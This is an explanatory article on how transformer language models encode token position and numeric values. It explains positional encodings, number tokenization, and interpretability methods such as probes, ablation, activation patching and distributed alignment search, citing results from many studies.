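# How Transformer Language Models Represent Positions and Numbers

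## How do positions and numbers enter a transformer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer or a close relative of one. The model receives text as a list of integers, each of which identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The integer for a word doesn't encode where the word appears in the text, how many letters it has, or, for a number such as "471", how large the number is.

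Models nonetheless break lines at the right column and add three-digit numbers, so the information must be somewhere inside them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to find where it is and what form it takes. Much of what they have found is geometric, with quantities lying along lines, circles and curves in the space of a model's internal vectors. Understanding this work requires knowing the parts of a transformer, which information its designers supply, and which it learns in training.

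### The parts of the model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short numbers. Each token has an index in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. After this lookup, the model works only with vectors. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

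Every token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update for one layer in this form, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

Since each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the layers' contributions, and a researcher can separate the sum to study what each component added. Some recent designs complicate this. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Raschka describes how DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path and how Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses attention to link residuals across layers. Much of the research on numbers relies on GPT-J, Pythia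 and Llama 3, which keep the plain sum.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Each head multiplies every token's activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score how much token *i* should take from token *j*, the head computes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of all the tokens' values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of token *i*. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

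The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. In the standard design, any computation that depends on two tokens together must therefore use attention at some point.

After the last layer, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary by comparing it with the last token's final vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To write a passage, the model adds one token at a time to its input, running again after each one. Training adjusts all the matrices to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text, without anyone labeling the positions or explaining the digits.

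### Why order is a problem

Attention by itself ignores order, as Cirrincione (2026) proves in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*. The proof starts at the first layer, where the score between two tokens depends only on which tokens they are. Shuffling the input shuffles the table of scores in the same way, and softmax preserves this correspondence because it works on each row separately. Each token therefore leaves the first layer with the vector it would have had in the original order, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Without positional information, the word "bit" has the same final vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog".

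The proof leaves out the causal mask. Attention with a causal mask does not have this symmetry, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes. In one sentence "bit" can draw on "the dog" and in the other on "the man", so its two vectors differ. If a full stop ends each sentence, its first-layer result is the same in both, because it draws on the same collection of tokens. The result can differ only from the second layer on, when "dog" and "man" already carry traces of the tokens before them. A causal model can recover order this way, but it has to build the information up over layers, and designers have usually preferred to supply it directly.

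### Ways of supplying position

A position encoding supplies each token's position to the transformer. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sine waves, adding a vector of their values to each token's embedding. For a token at position *i*, the vector's entries come in pairs, sin(ω*i*) and cos(ω*i*), with a different frequency ω for each pair. Each pair acts like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once in about six tokens and the slowest once in roughly 60,000, so the hands together identify the position.

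BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) store a learned vector for each position in a table and add it to the embedding of the token at that position. Training can arrange these vectors in whatever way helps prediction. The table has a fixed length, so a token beyond the last row has no position vector.

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, without adding anything to the embedding. A head therefore gives more weight to nearby tokens unless the content of a more distant token raises its score enough to outweigh the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists BLOOM and MPT among the open models that use ALiBi.

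Llama, Qwen and Mistral use rotary encoding, or RoPE, which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) calls the default. It rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that RoPE acts inside the attention heads and does not modify the residual stream. Llama's stream therefore starts with only the token's identity, and the layers write any position information that appears there later. In GPT-2, by contrast, the stream contains a position vector from the start, which every later component can use.

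A transformer can also be given no positional encoding, an option researchers call NoPE. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without encodings on the same text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 13.10 with no encoding, 13.05 with learned vectors, 12.93 with sine waves and 12.51 with ALiBi. They then trained masked language models, which fill in gaps and have no causal mask. Those reached a perplexity of about 4 with any of the encodings and 147 with none, roughly as Cirrincione's theorem predicts. The causal mask thus supplies most of what a text-generating model needs, but omitting the encoding still seems to hurt performance. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping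 Their Positional Embeddings*, found that models without an encoding lagged behind rotary ones throughout training.

The choice has become less settled since. Many newer models are hybrids, in which most layers handle only nearby text or pass along a running summary of it, and a few "global" layers attend to everything. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in those global layers from rotary encoding to partial rotary encoding to none. Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July 2026, has no position encoding in any layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits it entirely. Most of its layers track order by processing the text recurrently, one token after another. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released the same month, learns an adjustment to the attention scores based on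 the distance between tokens. Raschka notes that in its global layers this adjustment reaches back only 1,024 tokens, so text further away gets no explicit position signal, although the model accepts about a million tokens.

### Why numbers are a problem

Transformers have a dedicated mechanism for representing position, but usually none for representing the size of a number. The token "327" has an index that selects a row of the embedding matrix, and before training that row holds random numbers. The model never calculates with the index, so training would go just as well if the whole vocabulary were renumbered at random. The model can learn that 327 comes right after 326, or that it ends in the same digit as 17, only from the contexts in which these tokens appear.

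Tokenizers make this harder by splitting numbers in different ways. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It was a method for compressing text and doesn't take place value into account. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which three-digit numbers had their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary; 710 might have one while 711 did not. Designers later imposed rules, with some making every digit a separate token and others giving a token to each number of one to three digits. The table uses counts from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, and from *Convergent Evolution* (2026). Its last row uses the classification in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026).

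| Model | Integers that have a single token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 |
| GPT-J | 0 to 361, with a leading space |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 to 999 |
| Llama 2, Gemma, Qwen | 0 to 9 |

These differences affect what a model has to learn. Gemma splits 99 into two tokens and 100 into three, so the number of tokens gives a rough idea of size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) records that Llama 3 uses one token for each, so the token count doesn't distinguish them. However, multi-digit tokens shorten the arithmetic. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) shows that three-digit tokens act as digits in base 1,000 if numbers are split from the right. The sum 44505 + 9416 then has two columns, 505 + 416 and 44 + 9. The addition table is much larger, though, with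 a million pairs of "digits" instead of the hundred in base 10.

Most tokenizers of this type cut from the left, however. That turns 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, so the value of each token depends on how many digits follow it. Singh and Strouse tested the effect on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, forces the cuts to start from the right. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. To check whether the commas helped only because they were familiar or gave the model extra tokens to compute with, Singh and Strouse also tried other separators, which worked about as well, and separators that kept the left-to-right cuts, which did not help. The errors also support this explanation. With left-to-right cuts, when the answer was longer than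 both numbers being added, its tokens did not line up with theirs. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these sums right, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models of 0.9 billion parameters from scratch on arithmetic and found that single-digit tokens gave the best results.

### From "327 + 471 =" to vectors

Llama 3.1's number tokens contain only digits, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to that model. The model therefore splits "327 + 471 =" into five tokens: 327, a plus sign with the space before it, a space, 471, and an equals sign with the space before it. Each token's index selects a row of the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's initial vector. At this point the vector for 327 contains no information about 471, and neither vector encodes its position in the sum.

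The 32 layers then add to each of the five vectors. The causal mask prevents information from later tokens from reaching the vector for 327. The vector for the equals sign can receive information from all the tokens before it, so attention heads can bring information about both numbers together there, and MLPs can process the combination. With normal spacing, a space follows the equals sign as a separate token, so the model predicts the space first and the answer on the next run. The answer, 798, is a single token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the model has to produce all three digits in one step.

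Gemma, by contrast, splits the two numbers in the same sum into six tokens and writes the answer as 7, then 9, then 8. It therefore writes the leading digit before the digits that a carry would depend on. This doesn't matter here, but in 327 + 481 the first digit of the answer is 8 only because the tens column carries. GPT-J has a different problem because 471 is outside the range of numbers for which it has single tokens.

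Researchers mostly avoid numbers that are split into several tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers from 0 to 99, so that every number and answer would be a single token in all three models they studied. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, lists its need for a "cooperative" tokenizer as its biggest limitation and leaves Qwen and Gemma to future work for that reason. Much of the evidence on how models represent numbers therefore concerns small integers in models that have a token for each.

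### Four ordered quantities

"Position" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. In the line "red, blue, green, 40", the number at the end is the eighth token under Llama 3's tokenizer, ends at the twentieth character, is the fourth item in the list, and has the value 40.

The character count, token position, item position and value can change separately. Replacing "green" with a longer word raises the character count, but 40 is still the fourth item. Adding a line break before "green" restarts the character count from zero and raises the token position by about one. Replacing 40 with 41 changes only the value.

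The four also reach the model in different ways. Designers build in a mechanism only for token position. The model is not given the character position in a line, and a token's index does not show how long the token is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line, which requires the model to learn the length of each token and add up the lengths since the last break. The order of items in a list, or of people in a story, depends on what counts as an item, and two neighbouring items may be two tokens apart or two hundred. A number's value comes from its digits and does not depend on where the number appears in the text.

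All four are ordered quantities, so 7 lies between 6 and 8 whether it counts tokens, characters or items, or is simply the number seven. Researchers can therefore study them in much the same way. They collect activations for each value, examine how these lie relative to one another, fit a small model called a probe to read the value out, and alter the activations to see whether the output changes. These methods can also be used on other ordered things. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) fitted a type of probe designed for numbers to days of the week and months of the year, and read them out with high accuracy.

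A model need not have one mechanism for every ordered quantity, even though the same tools work on them. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves like those for character counts in four other quantities, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found clean curves where a single token determines the value, and higher-dimensional or incoherent arrangements where the model has to combine several positions or extract a meaning. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) compared sizes, digits and months in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each lay roughly along a line in rank order, but each had its own set of directions, and the paper found no common direction for order itself.

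## How do researchers tell whether a model uses what it encodes?

Reading a quantity out of a model's activations, even accurately, shows that the information is there but not that later layers use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

### Reading a quantity out

The simplest reading method is the linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activation *h* at one layer and the true value *y* of the quantity being studied, and looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring *w*·*h* + *b* as close as possible to *y*. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in *y* that the probe predicts. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations after the first layer and predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. The activations therefore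 advance along some direction as the count grows. Their path is curved, though, and twists through several dimensions as it advances, like a spiral staircase that turns as it rises.

A classifying probe has a separate set of weights for each possible value and uses softmax to give each value a probability. It can follow a curve because it doesn't assume that the values lie in order along a line. Gurnee and colleagues trained one with a class for each count from 1 to 150, and its typical error was about five characters. Having so many more weights also makes such a probe more able to memorize its training data.

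Circular probes test whether a model represents numbers as repeating with some period *T*. Researchers train two linear probes on the model's activations, one to predict sin(2π*n*/*T*) and the other cos(2π*n*/*T*), where *n* is the number. If both succeed, the activation places *n* on a circle. With a period of 10, for example, 7 and 17 share a point. The pair of directions found by the probes is called a Fourier feature. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained circular probes for every period from 1 to 150 on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of addition problems, and reliably recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The short periods are stronger evidence of Fourier features, because a wave whose period is long compared with the range of numbers is almost a straight line, and probes could recover it from a representation of the number's size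 alone.

Principal component analysis is fitted without labels. Researchers first average the activations for each value, so differences in wording and topic mostly cancel, and then find the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. For the character count, six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among 150 averages. Plotting the averages along those directions shows the manifold, the curve along which the quantity varies. However, averages can look much tidier than individual activations, and the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones later layers use.

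The discrete Fourier transform suits numbers that have a token each. Suppose the embeddings of 0 to *N* − 1 stand in a row, and *x_n* is one coordinate of the embedding of *n*. For each whole number *k*, the transform computes

X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πi*kn*/*N*)

which compares the coordinate with a wave that completes *k* cycles over the range. Researchers add up the magnitudes over all coordinates and look for spikes. With 1,000 numbers, a spike at *k* = 100 indicates a period of 10. The transform tests every period that fits the range at once, though a spike does not imply structure that a model could use.

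A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a researcher naming the quantity first. It is a small network that converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *a* of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation. Zhang and colleagues write the two steps as

a = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

where σ is a non-linear function. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the values in *a*. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, and each feature stands for one direction. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of this method after early attempts with probes and patching had made little progress. They had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The dictionary contained ten features for the character count, each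 active over its own range of counts. This also illustrates a drawback, since the method had cut one continuous curve into ten pieces. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate in later layers.

### Controls for probes

A probe is trained on labeled examples, so it may memorize the labels instead of extracting the values from the activations. If the training examples include the token "327", the probe can learn to match that token to its label and do the same in a new sentence. Holding out some values from training prevents this. A probe that wasn't trained on 328 can predict its value correctly only if the vector for 328 fits a pattern shared by the other numbers.

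Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its success on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo because it could learn almost any labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

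When a probe predicts a quantity, researchers can compare it with a control probe trained on shuffled targets. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / control error), which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Position can also distort probe results in studies that aren't about position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each activation's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers beat it.

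*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds a comparison with a model whose weights are random. Probes can decode a surprising amount from such a model, because even random vectors differ from token to token.

### A probe that finds what the model ignores

These controls test only whether the information is present, so a probe can pass all of them and still read something that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a small model receives a digit *n* and has to answer "odd" or "even". Its activation has two coordinates, *n* itself and the remainder when *n* is divided by 2, so 7 becomes (7, 1) and 4 becomes (4, 0). The output layer answers "odd" if the second coordinate is above 0.5.

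A linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers every digit's value exactly, even for digits left out of its training. Setting the first coordinate to 4.5 for every digit erases the value but changes none of the model's answers. Adding 100 to that coordinate doesn't change them either. Changing the second coordinate of 7 from 1 to 0 changes the answer from "odd" to "even".

Belinkov points out that fitting a probe doesn't involve the model's output, so a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to read the property.

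### Removing information

The direct test is ablation, which removes a component or a subspace (a set of directions). In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than guess the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what remained.

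A probe of BERT's representations could identify whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. But removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech, which a probe identified with 92% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, a small sample, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property lowered word prediction. These figures come from words that BERT could see. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, as in its training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

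Deleting anything can hurt a model, so an ablation needs a baseline. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random dimensions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the loss had little to do with grammar. For coarse parts of speech, the random deletion left accuracy at 89.7%, while removing the part-of-speech information lowered it to 61.9%, which is convincing evidence that BERT uses that information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the original deletion method also makes random changes to the activations, and that mean projection and LEACE are more precise.

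A random subspace can be too easy a baseline, because there are many directions along which activations hardly vary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) instead draws random directions that match how the activations vary. It also runs its whole procedure on shuffled labels to measure how much effect the procedure produces by itself.

An ablation that doesn't change the model's output is hard to interpret. The model may not use the ablated information, or it may store a second copy elsewhere. Later components that are normally inactive can also take over when an earlier one is removed.

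### Swapping and steering

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on "327 + 471 = " and saves the activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on "327 + 472 = " and substitutes the saved activation at the same layer and token. If the answer moves from 799 towards 798, the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two sums.

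The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of 799 minus the logit of 798. Logits are the scores a model gives to vocabulary entries before softmax. A difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for 799 over 798. This measure detects partial shifts that a count of changed answers would miss.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activation, and needs no second input. To steer a Fourier feature, Feucht and colleagues read the current point on the circle and moved it to the angle of a different number.

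Patching and steering both require a subspace, and researchers rarely know in advance which one to use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94. Copying in the first unit's value for (1, 1), which is 0.60, ought to change the first input to 1 and the answer to "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false", because each unit mixes both inputs. After a rotation back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input, and swapping the first coordinate changes the answer to "true".

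Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might follow, with named variables, such as "add the offset to the month". For a given variable, the search then looks for directions along which a swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The swap is

h = h_o + R(R^T h_c − R^T h_o)

Here *h_o* is the activation for the original prompt and *h_c* is the activation for another prompt, the counterfactual. The columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular vectors of length one. Multiplying an activation by R^T gives its *k* coordinates along these vectors. Multiplying the difference between the two sets of coordinates by *R* gives the change to add to *h_o*, which leaves *h_o* the same in every direction perpendicular to these vectors. Gradient descent adjusts *R* while the model's weights stay fixed.

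Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions on questions about months. If the subspace holds the starting month, swapping in its contents from "six months after October" while the model processes "two months after April" should produce "December". Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. There are usually too many pairs of prompts to test them all, so researchers sample them at random, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. A score of 100% means that the algorithm predicts the network's behavior under the swaps tested, but not necessarily on other inputs or under other interventions.

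### When a successful intervention misleads

The search can find anything that changes the output, including routes that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first isn't connected to the output, and the second, which the paper calls dormant, could affect it but is always zero.

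With an original input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The two activations differ by 4 in the first unit. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, which play no part in the copying, spreads this difference across them, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores *x*, but it changes the output through the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs without the patch.

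They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, in a task that depends on which of two names came first in a sentence. Patching one direction in the MLP of layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 47%, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 141% before and 128% after. (Anything above 100% means that the patch reverses the model's preference on average.)

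Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third unit of the copying network, which clearly carries the signal, and the unit lost 80% of its effect. The check can therefore reject a correct explanation. They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial shifts matter because several components contribute to the answer, and three shifts of that size would change it.

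Wu and colleagues are right that this check isn't conclusive on its own. But they do not explain why patching one direction in GPT-2 had a large effect when patching the whole layer containing it had none. A subspace is more credible when patching the whole component also works. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to patch than the inside of an MLP.

Interventions can also create activations that no text would produce. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, and a patch combines the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*). The result, (*r*, *r*), is about 41% farther from the center than the disc's edge. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural range for almost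 any shape. It also measures such departures in three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary text leaves inactive. When Feucht and colleagues steered Fourier features, they had to move the point to ten times its usual distance from the center, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully override later computation.

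Researchers can check whether a patch changes the output only because it disrupts the model's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the length and direction of patched activations with the natural variation in unpatched ones, and repeats the patch at the next token. Both patches disturbed the activations about equally, but the original patch recovered 24% of the effect and the patch at the next token recovered none, so general disruption can't explain the result.

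### Readable but not steerable

Most of these experiments use fully trained models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) instead follows reading and steering through training, using six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, with four families of controlled answer-format tasks. Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance. For each combination, he trained a probe for the answer, measured how well the model's own output separated right from wrong, and then added the probe's direction to the activation. He compared the effect with that of adding random directions of the same length at the same place.

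The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 at every size. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.52, about chance, to 0.91 only at the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. The only positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, disappeared by step 16,000.

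According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal". The evidence that they become readable is stronger than the evidence that they become causal, because steering had no clear effect in any model, even at the end of training. About two of 48 results would fall outside the null range by chance. Results for both hypotheses fixed in advance about when control emerges were indeterminate, and a repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, counts as "weak" under the study's own rules.

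Xun's steering may have failed partly because he steered only along the probe's direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for steering. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations. Xun's result is therefore good evidence against using a probe's direction to control a model, but weaker evidence that the models didn't use the information.

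### A ladder of evidence

Findings about positions and numbers rest on evidence of four kinds, listed here from the least demanding to the most.

| Evidence | Experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the quantity and passes its controls | The information is present |
| Necessary | Ablation harms the behavior more than removing a random subspace does | The behavior depends on that subspace |
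| Sufficient to redirect | Patching or steering moves the output to the predicted value | The subspace can control the behavior |
| Mechanism traced | Researchers identify the components that write, transform and read the quantity, and test the steps | The model computes the answer in this way |

A finding can reach the third level without the second. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably changes the language in which a model writes, but removing it doesn't erase the model's information about language. The direction is probably one part of a more widely spread representation. Even when ablation and patching both succeed, the steps between the subspace and the answer can remain unknown, so tracing a mechanism takes more than these two methods. To trace the mechanism for line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues also had to find the attention heads that compare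 the character count with the line width.

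## Where does a model's record of token position come from?

Researchers can read token positions from the activations of text-generating models whether they use a table of position vectors, rotary encoding or no position encoding. GPT-2 gets its positions from such a table. A model without a table has to compute them from the causal mask, and that computation depends heavily on the first token of the text.

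### Learned position vectors

A position table is easy to study because it is the same for every text. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) took 512 position vectors each from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture. For each model, they fitted a linear regression to predict positions from vectors and tested it on vectors left out of the fit. The average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128. They also trained classifiers to judge which of two vectors belonged to the later position. The classifiers were wrong for 1.56% of pairs in GPT-2, 7.23% in RoBERTa and 19.72% in BERT.

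Wang and Chen think the training task explains much of the difference. BERT and RoBERTa fill gaps using the words on both sides, and nearby words are usually enough, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word from only the words before it. The task can't be the whole explanation, since BERT and RoBERTa share it and RoBERTa's vectors are much clearer. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches of text, its vectors resembled BERT's, which suggests that large batches help. BERT's table also has a visible break at position 128, because its training began with texts of 128 tokens and later moved to 512.

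Each of GPT-2 small's position vectors has 768 numbers, but in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia found that three directions account for about 90% of the variation among the vectors, and that the positions trace a helix along them. Of the nine GPT-2 models compared, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix. The first position lies far from the curve, and so does the last, which Yedidia could not explain. The vectors for the first hundred or so positions also vary partly along other directions. Token embeddings mostly lie outside the three main directions, so position and token information stay separate when the model adds the two vectors.

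One suggested reason that the position vectors form a helix, rather than a seemingly simpler straight line, is layer normalization, which rescales each activation to a standard size before the attention and MLP parts of a layer. This rescaling would remove much of the difference between positions if they differed mainly in vector length, but points on a helix can lie in different directions at a similar distance from the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this idea. A reader of Yedidia's post suggested that a helix could also let an attention head use one operation to look back *N* tokens from anywhere, because moving back a fixed number of tokens is the same rotation and slide wherever one starts. Both explanations are conjectures, and the findings about the table come from examining its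 vectors, not from changing them and running the model.

### Separating position from context

After the first layer, the activations mix position with everything else that the model has computed. Averaging over many texts can separate them. If *h*(*c*, *t*) is the activation at position *t* in text *c*, then

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + r(c, t)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part, pos(*t*), is the mean at position *t* minus μ, and the context part, ctx(*c*), is the mean over text *c* minus μ. The remainder, *r*, is whatever these three leave unexplained. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation has these values in two short texts:

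| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Text B | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The global mean is 6. The three positions have means of 3, 5 and 10, so their position parts are −3, −1 and 4. The texts have means of 5 and 7, so their context parts are −1 and 1. The last value in text B, 12, is the sum of the global mean (6), the position part (4), the context part (1) and a remainder (1).

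Before GPT-2's first layer, an activation is a token embedding plus a position vector. If the embeddings average to about the same vector at every position, the position parts trace the helix in the table. Models without a table start with no such curve and have to build one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, studied this process in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They trained versions of it further with different position encodings, or with none, and averaged activations over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position parts. By the seventh layer, the position parts of all the tokens were spread out evenly.

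The split describes activations but doesn't show whether later layers use the position part. Also, if every text opens with the same start token, the average at position 1 combines the effect of being first with the effect of being that token.

### Shifting the starting position

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) changed the position vectors but not the text. They added a constant *k* to the position of every token in a sentence, so with *k* = 100 the sentence took the vectors for positions 101, 102, 103 and so on. The distances between its tokens stayed the same. They kept a special opening token at position 1, because moving it reduced the models' performance even more.

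The first test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. GPT-2, OPT (a family of open models from Meta) and BART became much worse at this as the shift grew, while RoBERTa changed little. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. On six other tasks, OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters mostly did worse after a shift, and the larger ones were more sensitive to it. But the effect was erratic, and many prompts got their best results at a shifted position.

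These models therefore depend on absolute position even where only relative position should matter. However, the shift also puts a token at position 101 with almost nothing before it, which never happens in training. The text-generating models also get information about position from their causal mask, which the shift leaves unchanged, so this information conflicts with the shifted positions from the table. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this conflict may explain why these models did worst. If so, some of the damage comes from the conflict, and the experiment overstates how much the models rely on the table.

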